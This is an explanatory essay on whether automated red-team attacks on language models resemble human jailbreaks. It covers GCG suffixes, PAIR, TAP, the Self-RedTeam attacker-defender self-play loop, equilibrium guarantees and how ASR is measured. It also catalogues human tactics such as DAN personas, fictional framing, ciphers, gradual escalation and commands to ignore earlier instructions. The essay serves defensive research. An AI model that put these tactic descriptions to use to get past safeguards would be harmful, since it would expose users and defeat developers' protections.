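# Do machine-generated red-team attacks resemble human jailbreaks?

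## Jailbreaks, red teams and attackers trained against a defender

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets a language model to give a response its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. Programs and other language models now write them as well, in much larger numbers, and developers use these synthetic attacks to make their models more resistant. It is an open question how closely the synthetic attacks resemble human ones in wording, strategy and the way they unfold over a conversation, and the answer affects how much protection the models gain.

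A language model learns to refuse late in training. It first learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that such collections contain a substantial amount of objectionable content. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning to show the model finished examples of good behaviour, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to harmful and harmless requests, and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The resulting model has a strong tendency to refuse but could still produce the harmful text. A request that fails when a user puts it plainly may succeed when the user presents it as fiction, gives the model a persona to play, or works up to it over several messages.

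Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before someone with worse intentions does. The attackers may be employees, paid specialists or competition entrants, and increasingly they are programs, because human red-teamers are expensive. Developers can also use successful attacks for adversarial training, in which they put each attack to the model again and reward a safe reply. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated red-teamer at OpenAI, explains why a fixed set of attacks works badly for this training. The set is small, so the model can overfit to its patterns and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the particular defence.

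### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack, or the weakness of a defender, as an attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Other studies count differently. Wallace and colleagues, for instance, report the percentage of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, however many the attacker tried.

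The number of tries makes a large difference to ASR. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try and about 60% of the time over 90 tries, though the attack has not improved. Comparisons between a person's ASR and a program's therefore have to account for how many tries each had. Chouldechova and colleagues liken ignoring this to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

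How a study judges success matters as much as the count. In 2023, studies usually searched each reply for stock phrases and counted the attack as successful if they found none. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints the list it took from Zou and colleagues, which includes various apologies, "As an AI" and the word "illegal". With this list, gibberish counts as a success, and full instructions count as a failure if the reply mentions that the act is illegal. Later studies use classifiers trained for the purpose, or prompt a general model to grade the reply, sometimes against a rubric. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) cautions that the classifiers are also flawed, because a reply can contain harmful content without fulfilling the request.

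The accuracy of these judges varies widely. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) checked several against three experts on 200 prompts and replies. The rule-based judge agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, while GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B agreed more than 90% of the time. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless, which inflates ASR. Three small general models rarely flagged harmless replies but caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. With the worst of them as judge, a defender that had given hundreds of harmful replies would appear to have given very few.

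### How machines write attacks

The early automated methods date from 2023 and are now mostly baselines. Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a suffix to an unchanged harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to shortlist single-token changes to the suffix that would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The suffixes tend to be unreadable. Some that Zou and colleagues optimised on small open models also worked on commercial ones, succeeding on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% of requests to Claude.

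AutoDAN, from the same year, uses a genetic algorithm to generate readable prompts through selection, crossover and mutation, keeping those that come closest to succeeding. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses an attacker model to write a prompt and revise it after each reply from the defender, often finding a working attack in fewer than twenty queries. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) organises similar rewriting as a branching search.

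In all of these, the attacker stays the same from one target to the next, but the remaining family consists of attackers that learn. A developer has a language model write attacks and uses reinforcement learning to reward the ones that work. Perez and colleagues tried a version of this in 2022, against a defender that did not change. In co-training, the attacker and defender adapt to each other, and when one model plays both parts, this is called self-play.

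Co-training has since moved from small academic models into production. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a population of defenders, using as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red mainly produces prompt injections, which are attacks placed in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file, to divert it from its task. The academic systems that produce jailbreaks are smaller and easier to follow.

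### One loop, step by step

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents such a system, Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

Each round starts from a seed, a plain request from a stock of 26,000. Half the seeds are harmful (write a program that deletes government files) and half are benign but sound similar (write a program that reads public government files). The benign seeds are included because, if every prompt were harmful, the defender could win every round by refusing everything. Half the seeds of each kind go to the defender unaltered, and the attacker rewrites the rest.

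The attacker is instructed to turn a harmful seed into a more complex version that will get past the defender's safeguards, and a benign seed into a harmless prompt that looks like a jailbreak. It writes out its reasoning in private before writing the new prompt, and the defender receives only the prompt. The defender is the same model under a different instruction, and it also reasons in private before it replies.

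A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Based on these labels, the defender gains *h* for a harmless reply and loses *h* for a harmful one. It also gains *f* for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses *f* for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's total, so this part of the game is zero-sum.

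| Rewritten prompt | Defender's reply | Defender receives | Attacker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −*h* − *f* | +*h* + *f* |
| Harmful | Refusal | +*h* + *f* | −*h* − *f* |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | +*h* − *f* | −*h* + *f* |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +*h* + *f* | −*h* − *f* |
| Benign | Refusal | +*h* − *f* | −*h* + *f* |

The attacker does best when it gets the defender to answer a harmful prompt harmfully, but it also does fairly well when it gets the defender to refuse a harmless one.

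All the rows depend on the label of the rewritten prompt, not of the seed, so an attacker could change the subject and turn every benign seed into a harmful prompt. The defender would then see only harmful prompts and could again do well by refusing everything. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add a revision faithfulness reward that applies only to the attacker. The attacker gains a fixed amount if the judge gives the rewrite the same label as the seed, harmful or benign, and loses that amount if the label changes.

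This is a coarse test of intent because it compares labels rather than meanings. The attacker would still be rewarded for a rewrite that swapped one crime for another. It is instructed to stay on topic, but the reward does not enforce this. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loop in which the judge is a third player that also learns. It uses a stricter test, in which another model checks whether the rewrite keeps the seed's core meaning and goal.

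The last step, after a batch of rounds, is to update the model with reinforcement learning. Outputs that received more reward than usual for their role become more likely, and the others become less likely. The attacker and defender share one set of weights. Liu and colleagues calculate the usual reward separately for each role, which they found particularly important because the single model is learning from opposite signals. Training also includes two smaller terms: a reward for following the required format, and a KL penalty for drifting from the text the starting model would write. The updated model then plays both roles in the next round. A full run lasts 200 steps and takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

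Sharing one model between the two sides is the most contested part of the design. Liu and colleagues defend it because it uses fewer resources and lets a model find its own blind spots instead of overfitting to an outside attacker. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) makes the same choice. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) object that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is therefore an unsafe defender, and that training for the two roles can interfere. They keep two separate models, as does *MAGIC* (2026). Liu and colleagues report some evidence of interference themselves. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B, the attacker also began refusing, and declined to write 1,144 of 4,527 attacks. With three Qwen models the rate was about one in a thousand or less, so the problem seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

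### What the reward leaves out

The attacker's reward depends on four things: the harm of the reply, whether the reply is a refusal, the format, and whether the labels of the seed and the rewrite match. None of these depends on whether the attack reads like something a person would type or uses a device a person would think of. The written instruction specifies prompts that are complex, effective and on topic, and doesn't mention resemblance to human attacks either.

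The seeds don't contain human jailbreaks either. They come from WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset. Part of that dataset consists of attacks built on tactics that its makers collected from real users' conversations with chatbots, but Liu and colleagues hold that part back for testing and train on the plain requests. The KL penalty pulls attacks somewhat towards ordinary text, and Paulus and colleagues say the one in their own system keeps attacks human-readable. But the penalty's reference point is a language model's writing, so an attack can be readable and still be one that no forum user would produce.

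In theory this need not matter. Liu and colleagues prove that if the zero-sum game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt, including any that a person might write. Suppose some prompt still broke the defender at equilibrium. The attacker could win every round by sending that prompt each time, so its equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. But the defender would lose no rounds if it refused everything, so it could do better by switching, which means the game was not at equilibrium.

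The theorem describes an endpoint, and Liu and colleagues are clear that training is not guaranteed to reach it. "Safe" in the theorem means that the judge rates a response as safe. After 200 steps, a real defender has trained against only a sample of possible attacks, chosen by its own attacker, whose reward does not depend on what people do. This leaves open how much of what the defender learned would protect it if people attacked it in other ways.

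## What "realism" means here and why it might matter

People call a machine-written attack unrealistic if no person would word it that way or if no person would think of the plan behind it. Some also use the word when training on machine attacks fails to protect a model from human ones. An attack can do well by one of these standards and badly by the others, so each needs its own name.

*Surface naturalness* is how closely an attack's wording resembles ordinary human text. It is a property of individual prompts, and researchers often estimate it with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a given language model.

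*Strategic resemblance* is how closely machine attacks match the mix of tactics and multi-step plans in human ones. A tactic is the device an attack relies on, such as a persona, a fictional frame or coded language. Only a collection of attacks can have strategic resemblance. If an attacker model wrote only persona prompts, each prompt would use a human tactic, but the collection would look very different from a human corpus that mixes personas with many other tactics.

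*Transfer* is how much training against one kind of attack protects against another. Measuring it requires training a defender on machine attacks and then testing it on human ones, because reading the attacks can't show whether the protection carries over.

Work on automated red-teaming often reports strength and diversity, which both differ from realism. Strength is how often the attacks succeed, and a very strong attack may not resemble anything a person has ever sent. Diversity is how much the attacks differ from one another. Liu and colleagues measure it by the overlap in word sequences between attacks and by the similarity of their sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Both measures compare machine attacks only with other machine attacks, so a set could score very well on them and contain nothing that a person would write.

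Validity means that a real attacker could send the input. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The most constrained attacker receives an input, such as a photograph, and may change it only in ways that no human would notice. Some attackers may make any change that preserves the input's content. Others may send anything that would not make an onlooker suspicious, and still others may send anything that carries a required payload (malware, for example, must still run). The least constrained attacker can send anything. These limits matter a great deal in some fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that the features measured by network intrusion detection systems are highly correlated and constrained, so many attacks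 that work in theory are infeasible.

A chatbot user has far more freedom. The prompt has to convey a harmful request somehow, but the user can enter any text, and usually no one else has to be fooled. Unless the developer filters out strange-looking text, a user could send nearly any jailbreak, including the ones that look least human.

### Four hard cases

| Attack | Who wrote the text | Reads like human text? | Uses a human tactic? |
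|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix that a person pastes in | A program | No | No |
| Cipher that an expert devises | A person | No | Yes |
| Fluent prompt with no known human tactic | A model | Yes | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Machine text built from human tactics | A model | Usually | Yes |

When a person pastes a machine-generated suffix into a prompt, it is hard to say whether the attack is human or synthetic. It would appear in a log of jailbreaks that people sent, but not in a corpus of jailbreaks that people wrote. The log is the better guide to the attacks a defender faces. Suffixes like Zou and colleagues' can transfer from one model to another, so one person with the technical skill to make them could supply many people without it. People can also start using any other synthetic attack that leaks.

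A person wrote the cipher attack, but a test of surface naturalness would reject it. A developer who kept only low-perplexity attacks for training, hoping to make the training set more realistic, would discard all attacks like it.

A fluent prompt that uses an unfamiliar tactic is hard to detect. Liu and colleagues compared attackers' strategies by having GPT-4o label each attack with its dominant tactic from a published list of 35. A prompt that used a tactic not on the list would probably get the closest label and so look familiar. Such a prompt may also be unrealistic only temporarily, since a person could later discover the same tactic.

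Machine text built from human tactics has the best claim to realism, and the part of WildJailbreak that Liu and colleagues held back for testing is of this type. But the model may use these tactics less skilfully than people do, or in different proportions, and it may put into one message what a person would spread over ten.

### The argument that a gap leaves defenders exposed

The case for caring about realism has three premises and a conclusion:

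1. Machine attacks differ from the attacks people make.
2. Training protects a model mainly against attacks close to those it trained on.
3. People are among the attackers who matter.
4. So a defender hardened on machine attacks stays exposed to people.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that expert humans still routinely break models and defences that automated methods fail to break. Human-written attacks may become less important if people hand more of the work to attacker models, because the attacks they send will then be machine-generated too.

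Image classification offers a clear precedent for the claim that protection stays local. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. It had withstood many attacks by other researchers, but all under a rule that no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they dropped the rule and altered only the background, leaving every digit legible, the defence failed every time. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the classifier, and half the time they found an error within six queries.

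Language models may generalise better than this. Classifying digits doesn't require learning what a disguise is, but a language model could learn to detect a harmful request under any disguise. The defenders in Self-RedTeam became more resistant to a set of human persona jailbreaks that they had not trained on, so some protection can transfer to unfamiliar attacks.

It is easy to show that machine attacks differ from human ones in some way, but the argument requires them to differ in the respects that determine how far protection spreads. Differences in sentence length, spelling or politeness wouldn't matter if the defender reacts to the tactic. Evidence that machine attacks have unusual wording, combined with evidence that protection doesn't spread from one tactic to another, therefore wouldn't show that protection against machine attacks fails against human ones.

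### How much exposure a gap allows

Let H be the distribution of attacks that people send and M the distribution of attacks that the machine attacker sends. For each attack x, let p(x) be the probability that the defender gives a harmful response. The success rate per attempt against this defender is R_H for human attacks, the average of p(x) over H, and R_M for machine attacks, the average over M.

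The total variation distance between H and M is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of attacks. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. It limits how far apart the two rates can be:

|R_H − R_M| ≤ TV(H, M)

This is because the difference R_H − R_M equals the sum over all attacks of (H(x) − M(x)) × p(x). Since p(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the defender always fails on attacks that are more common among people than machines and never fails on the rest. The sum then equals the total variation distance. If a defender responds harmfully to 2% of machine attacks and the distance is 0.30, it responds harmfully to at most 32% of human attacks.

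Another bound uses the ratio of the two distributions. If no attack is more than K times as common among people as it is among machine attacks, then

R_H ≤ K × R_M

With K = 5 and R_M = 0.02, the human rate is at most 10%. This bound is useful when people and the machine use the same attacks in different proportions. If people use even one attack that the machine never produces, K is infinite and the bound no longer limits the human rate.

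The way round this is to treat the uncovered attacks separately. Suppose that 85% of human attacks are of kinds that the machine attacker also produces. Taken by themselves, these have a distribution that is nowhere more than five times that of the machine attacks, so K = 5. The machine attacker never produces the remaining 15%. R_M is again 0.02. For the covered attacks, the harmful rate is at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. For the uncovered ones there is no information, so the bound has to allow for failure every time:

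R_H ≤ 0.85 × 5 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.085 + 0.15 = 0.235

A defender that withstands 98% of machine attacks could therefore fail on almost a quarter of human ones. Most of that bound comes from the uncovered 15%. If the developer halved R_M to 0.01 by training for longer, the bound would fall only to about 0.19. Halving the uncovered share to 7.5%, with K and R_M unchanged, would lower it to about 0.17. In this example, teaching the attacker new kinds of attack lowers the bound more than training the defender for longer against the old kinds.

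These are all upper limits, so a large distance allows for exposure but doesn't prove it. Suppose two defenders face human and machine attacks that don't overlap at all, so the distance is at its maximum of 1. One defender refuses every request, so its harmful rate is zero on both kinds of attack. The other has memorised the machine attacks and refuses only those, so its harmful rate on machine attacks is also zero, but people might break it every time. H and M are the same for both defenders. They differ in how they generalise, which only a test of transfer can reveal. Even with a large distance, the human rate could be lower than the machine rate if the machine attacks are stronger.

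The formulas are also of little practical use when applied to exact wording. Two authors almost never write the same long prompt, so the distance between any two sets of prompts is close to 1, even when people wrote both. The bounds become informative only at a coarser level, such as tactics. H and M then list each tactic's share of the prompts, and the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those shares.

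The coarser version assumes that the defender is equally vulnerable to human and machine prompts that use the same tactic, but a skilled person may use a persona far more effectively than an attacker model does. The bound on the difference therefore needs an extra term, the largest gap in success rate between human and machine prompts within any one tactic. So strategic resemblance is informative about exposure to the extent that tactics, rather than execution, determine whether an attack works.

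The formulas also treat H as fixed, but people change what they send when it stops working. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who move before the defender from those who move after. If attackers move first, committing to a method that doesn't depend on the defender, their attacks form a stable distribution, and the developer can collect samples and train on them. If they move second and react to the particular defender, there is no stable distribution. A defender with a low R_H today may have a high one next month if somebody posts a working prompt from the uncovered 15% and others copy it.

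### The equilibrium objection

A supporter of co-training could accept all this and reply that co-training is meant to achieve more than a low R_M. At a Nash equilibrium of the game between attacker and defender, the defender is safe on every prompt, so p(x) is zero everywhere. R_H is then zero for any H, and it doesn't matter whether the attacker resembled a person.

Liu and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that in the idealised game, a defender at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe response, at least 0 for a safe one and exactly 0 for a bare refusal. If some prompt x₀ still drew an unsafe response, the attacker could always send it and hold the defender's reward to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

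For the theorem, it is enough that the attacker could send x₀, even if it never does. The theorem can therefore cover human prompts that appear nowhere in training, which makes it a serious answer to the argument from realism.

The proof applies to a defender that gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. With sampling, the same argument shows only that the defender's *average* reward on each prompt is at least 0. If a safe and helpful reply to some prompt earned +1, the defender could in principle reply unsafely half the time and still average 0. The attacker would gain nothing by exploiting this if it could already hold the defender to 0 on other prompts. The rewards that Self-RedTeam uses in practice rule this out, because the defender can earn the same top score on every prompt by refusing the harmful ones and answering the benign ones.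 The attacker could therefore gain from any prompt that sometimes drew unsafe replies.

The other limits are harder to remove. One is that training may never reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues note that the defender's rate of harmless replies settled near 100% during training, and take this as a sign that the defender had come close to the safe region the theorem predicts. But the attacks came from the defender's own training partner, so the rate measures R_M. All five trained defenders still gave harmful replies to some jailbreaks in the test sets, which a defender at the theorem's equilibrium would not do.

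The attacker in the theorem is also less free than a person. Self-RedTeam's extra rewards, for following the format and for keeping a seed's label, are not zero-sum. To preserve the theorem, Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as rules about which strategies the players may use. The defender must not refuse benign requests. The attacker must follow the format and remain able to write benign prompts, so the guarantee covers only attackers that do both.

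Liu and colleagues say that it carries over unchanged. Strictly, the proof needs a small repair, because it uses an attacker who always sends x₀ and a defender who refuses everything, and both break the new rules. They can be replaced with an attacker who sends x₀ only when the seed is harmful and a defender who refuses only harmful prompts. In practice, training penalises violations rather than ruling them out, and a large enough penalty keeps the game's solution within a bounded distance of the restricted equilibrium.

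For human attackers, these rules matter less than the game's format, in which each round is one attack and one reply. A person can read a refusal, change course and try again in the same conversation, but the Self-RedTeam attacker cannot. A defender that was safe on every possible text would also be safe on every possible transcript, but the attacker never writes the later messages of a conversation, so the game doesn't train the defender on them.

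The theorem concerns safety only as the judge measures it. If the judge labels a harmful reply harmless, the attacker gets no reward and the defender no penalty, so the attack that drew the reply can persist even at equilibrium. Coded language is an obvious candidate, because a judge that can't decode a reply is unlikely to recognise the harm in it. Liu and colleagues found that their defenders also improved when different judges scored the replies, so training probably didn't just exploit the quirks of one classifier, though several judges could still miss the same harms.

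The objection would hold for a defender that had reached equilibrium against an unrestricted attacker under a perfect judge. A real defender still responds unsafely to some prompts, and which ones depends largely on which prompts its attacker tried. If the attacker never tried the kinds of prompts people write, the remaining unsafe prompts may be the ones people find.

### The strongest attacker or the likely one

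Computer security researchers have long disagreed about whether developers should care what people actually do. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should face the strongest possible attacker, one who knows how it works, adapts to it and has ample computing power. They trace this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. By this standard, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure, even if no present attacker would go to that trouble.

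This severity is a response to a long record of defences that seemed to work until someone attacked them harder. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference, and argued that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Nasr and colleagues did much the same for language models. They attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against the majority, though most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero. One of them, RPO, adds a protective prompt that its designers had optimised against a collection of earlier attacks. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time. One of that attacker's successful prompts presented the request as material for a spy thriller,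 so a strong machine attack can also use a familiar human tactic.

On the other side, Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers that defended classifiers against tiny changes to an image. They could not find a real product for which it made sense to assume that an attacker's changes had to be imperceptible. In the popular example of a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, an attacker could more easily knock the sign over, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. They also objected that many of the defended models made more mistakes on ordinary images than the originals did, which made them easier to defeat by trying ordinary images until one failed.

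Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, make a similar complaint about security research in general: researchers publish powerful algorithmic attacks, while real-world evidence suggests that attackers get by with simple tactics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients. Simple tactics can still do damage. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites a collection of over 9,000 phishing sites that got past a commercial detector, and notes that attackers craft such pages from their knowledge of phishing.

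Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, took a position between the two in the same paper. He argues that assuming an attacker is never present is too optimistic and assuming one is always present is too pessimistic, so a developer should try to approximate the conditions of deployment. In the paper's example from image classification, one hardened model was less accurate on ordinary inputs but did better under attack, so choosing it over an undefended model made sense only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from the attacker in question. A chatbot developer could use the same reasoning to decide how much training to devote to suffixes, personas or long conversations, if anyone had reliable figures for how often each occurs.

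The argument for focusing on likely attackers is weaker for jailbreaks than for stop signs. It rests largely on some attacks being impossible or much more trouble than the alternatives, but a chatbot user can paste in a strange prompt as easily as type a normal one. Lack of access to gradients is not much of an obstacle either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best, which is the same general kind of search as GCG but needs no gradients. If a jailbreak works for everyone, only one person has to search for it.

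The worst-case view also gives developers a reason to study people. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image classification, cheap algorithms broke defences far more effectively than any human could, so researchers could safely ignore human attackers. With language models, automated attacks are slow and expensive, and skilled people routinely outperform them. A test against the strongest available attacker therefore has to include humans because of their skill, regardless of how common they are. The two views still differ on attacks that work but that nobody uses. For Nasr and colleagues, one such success is enough to show that a defence is not robust. For Gilmer and colleagues, it has to be weighed against simpler attacks that are more likely to happen.

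Gilmer and colleagues also suggest a test that either side could use. Because attempts to measure worst-case robustness had so often given false reassurance, they propose keeping whole families of attack out of training and testing the defence on those, as a stand-in for attacks nobody has anticipated. They warn that this is unlikely to be a complete solution against an intelligent adversary. Human jailbreaks are an obvious family to hold out if a defender has trained only on machine attacks, and testing on them estimates R_H without assuming anything about the distance between H and M.

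## What human jailbreaks look like

Nobody has a random sample of human jailbreaks to compare machine attacks with. The existing collections come from forum users, people chatting with a public bot, recruited workers, bug-bounty hunters and government specialists. These groups write very different attacks, so whether machine attacks look human depends a good deal on which group they are compared with.

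### Prompts that people posted

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, users began posting prompts that told it to become a character with no rules. The best known of these characters is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Shen, Chen and colleagues named their 2023 study of jailbreaks shared online, *Do Anything Now*, after it. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues reused that study's collection of prompts in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) and counted 1,405 jailbreaks in it, alongside 13,735 ordinary prompts.

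A posted jailbreak is often a template with a gap for the user's own request. Its author has usually tested it and thinks it worth sharing. A collection of these posts therefore leaves out failed drafts, jailbreaks that people kept to themselves, and anything that worked only as part of a particular conversation. It also doesn't show how often people used each prompt.

Hawkins and colleagues labelled some of the posted jailbreaks by pattern. Of the 272 labels they report, 112 are for playing a character. Another 94 are for claims of special privilege, such as telling the model that it is a superior version of itself or in an unrestricted mode. Only 10 are for ethical appeals. Their scheme has no category for ciphers, and they left out prompts that look like random characters, so the counts can't show how common obfuscation is on forums.

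The prompts also share a lot of vocabulary. Words such as "OpenAI", "ethics", "guidelines" and "DAN" are common because the prompts refer to the model and the rules the user wants it to drop. When Hawkins and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector with one type of jailbreak held out, it still caught 92% to 100% of that type. It did worst on ethical appeals, which are the least like the rest. Most of the type labels came from classifiers that were just over 80% accurate, so some prompts of the held-out type probably stayed in the training data. Even so, the forum collection seems fairly uniform in wording.

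### Messages from ordinary chatbot users

People also try to get around refusals in private. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched two public logs of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for tactics that an attacker model could recombine. They used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, the dataset from which Self-RedTeam takes its seeds.

They began with conversations of one message and one reply in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the message or the reply. They then sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the prompt if a classifier judged the new reply harmful. This left about 16,850 prompts. They reasoned that Tulu2-7B would refuse a plain harmful request, so a prompt that got through probably contained some trick.

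That filter is imperfect. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a model with the same training gave harmful answers to 20.8% of plain requests from a standard benchmark. Some of the 16,850 prompts are therefore probably not jailbreaks, and the list of tactics drawn from them includes asking politely and making an unusual request directly.

Unlike red-teamers, these users had not been told to break the system, as Jiang and colleagues point out, and many of them just wanted something the chatbot was reluctant to write. Four of the 20 most common groups of tactics have names that mention sexual or explicit content. A developer worried about weapons or cyberattacks would learn from these logs how ordinary users phrase things, but would see few people seriously pursuing those goals.

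Collections of prompts also show little about how people arrive at them. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie and colleagues interviewed people who attack language models, and catalogued 35 techniques. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a study in which 92 participants with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks. Interviews can uncover techniques that leave no trace in a log, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to describe. A list of techniques also doesn't show how often people use them. Participants in a study may give up sooner than someone who badly wants the answer.

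### The main classes of tactic

In a persona jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a character whose rules differ from the model's own. The character may be an evil chatbot, an assistant freed from its restrictions, or a lover. Some users have the model answer as two characters, one well behaved and one not. The user can also play a role, such as a superior officer giving orders.

Fictional framing changes the reason for the request by presenting the harmful content as a scene in a story, a play script or an event in a world without laws. In professional framing, the user claims to need the material for work as a comedy writer, researcher or security tester. Framing and personas often appear together because a story needs characters.

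In a moral appeal, the user argues that answering is the right thing to do. They may present a dilemma in which refusing causes more harm, or attach a good cause to the request. In related prompts, the user pressures the model by blaming it in advance for failing to comply, or by claiming that everyone affected has consented. The user may also appeal to urgency by saying there is no time to hesitate. Urgency isn't among the tactics that Jiang and colleagues identified by hand.

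Obfuscation disguises a request to avoid detection. Mild versions replace a harmful word with a pseudonym or a softer expression, or put the request in a table or a data file. Stronger versions use a cipher, so people and simple filters can't read the message without decoding it.

Splitting breaks a request into pieces that look harmless by themselves and leaves the model to assemble them. The pieces may be in one message or several.

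Gradual escalation starts with something the model will accept and moves towards the real request in small steps. A person can do this over many messages, reacting to each reply, as the attackers did in the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks experiment. Jiang and colleagues kept only single-message conversations, so their collection can't contain escalation across messages. The nearest thing in it is a prompt for a story that becomes steadily more extreme.

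Many human prompts also contain direct commands to ignore earlier instructions, leave out apologies and warnings, or begin the reply with words of agreement. These commands usually accompany another tactic.

Hawkins and colleagues relay two explanations for why such devices work. One is that a model's abilities and its safety goals can conflict. This fits personas and commands, because the model has learned to follow instructions, and following these ones means dropping its rules. The other is that safety training may not generalise to content unlike its examples, which fits ciphers better.

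### How often users rely on each tactic

Jiang and colleagues' taxonomy has two levels. They first read about 200 prompts from the logs and defined 35 tactics by hand. They then gave these definitions to GPT-4, which reduced every prompt to the plain request underneath and listed all its tactics, with an excerpt and a reason for each. GPT-4 could also name and define new tactics. This produced 105,438 instances of tactics, and an automated step merged those with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters.

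People had fewer different ideas than the number of clusters suggests. For example, two of the 20 largest clusters are coded language with symbols and coded language for explicit content, which most readers would call one tactic. The table below groups the 20 largest clusters into broader classes. Jiang and colleagues give each cluster's share but don't group the clusters this way.

| Class | Clusters among the 20 largest | Combined share of mined tactics |
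|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | Fictional justifications (5.3%), competition narratives (1.1%), alternate universes (0.8%), gradual narrative progression (0.4%) | 7.6% |
| Direct commands | Specific detailed instructions (5.9%), removal of ethical considerations (1.2%) | 7.1% |
| Persona | Non-ethical characters (1.7%), detailed personas (1.4%), sexual characters (0.9%), popular characters (0.3%) | 4.3% |
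| Obfuscation and softening | Symbols as code (0.9%), milder expressions (0.8%), coded language for explicit content (0.3%) | 2.0% |
| Scientific framing | Harmful act presented as a study (0.8%) | 0.8% |
| Other | Six clusters, the largest being "dehumanization of AI" (2.0%) | 4.6% |

The 20 clusters together make up only 26.4% of the total, and the other 5,668 make up the rest. The percentages look small partly because each prompt uses several tactics, 6.26 on average. If the percentages are shares of individual tactic instances, fictional justifications could appear in up to a third of all prompts (5.3% × 6.26 ≈ 33%).

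Jiang and colleagues ran the same count on other collections, including attacks written by PAIR, TAP and PAP. In PAP, a model rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. Another collection, HH-RLHF, contains conversations in which recruited workers tried to get harmful replies from a model.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Prompts analysed | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Chatbot users | 8,981 | 6.93 |
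| *Do Anything Now* | People sharing jailbreaks | 666 | 6.57 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot users | 7,873 | 5.49 |
| TAP | A model | 398 | 4.68 |
| PAIR | A model | 400 | 4.64 |
| PAP | A model | 398 | 3.93 |
| HH-RLHF | Recruited workers | 500 | 1.77 |

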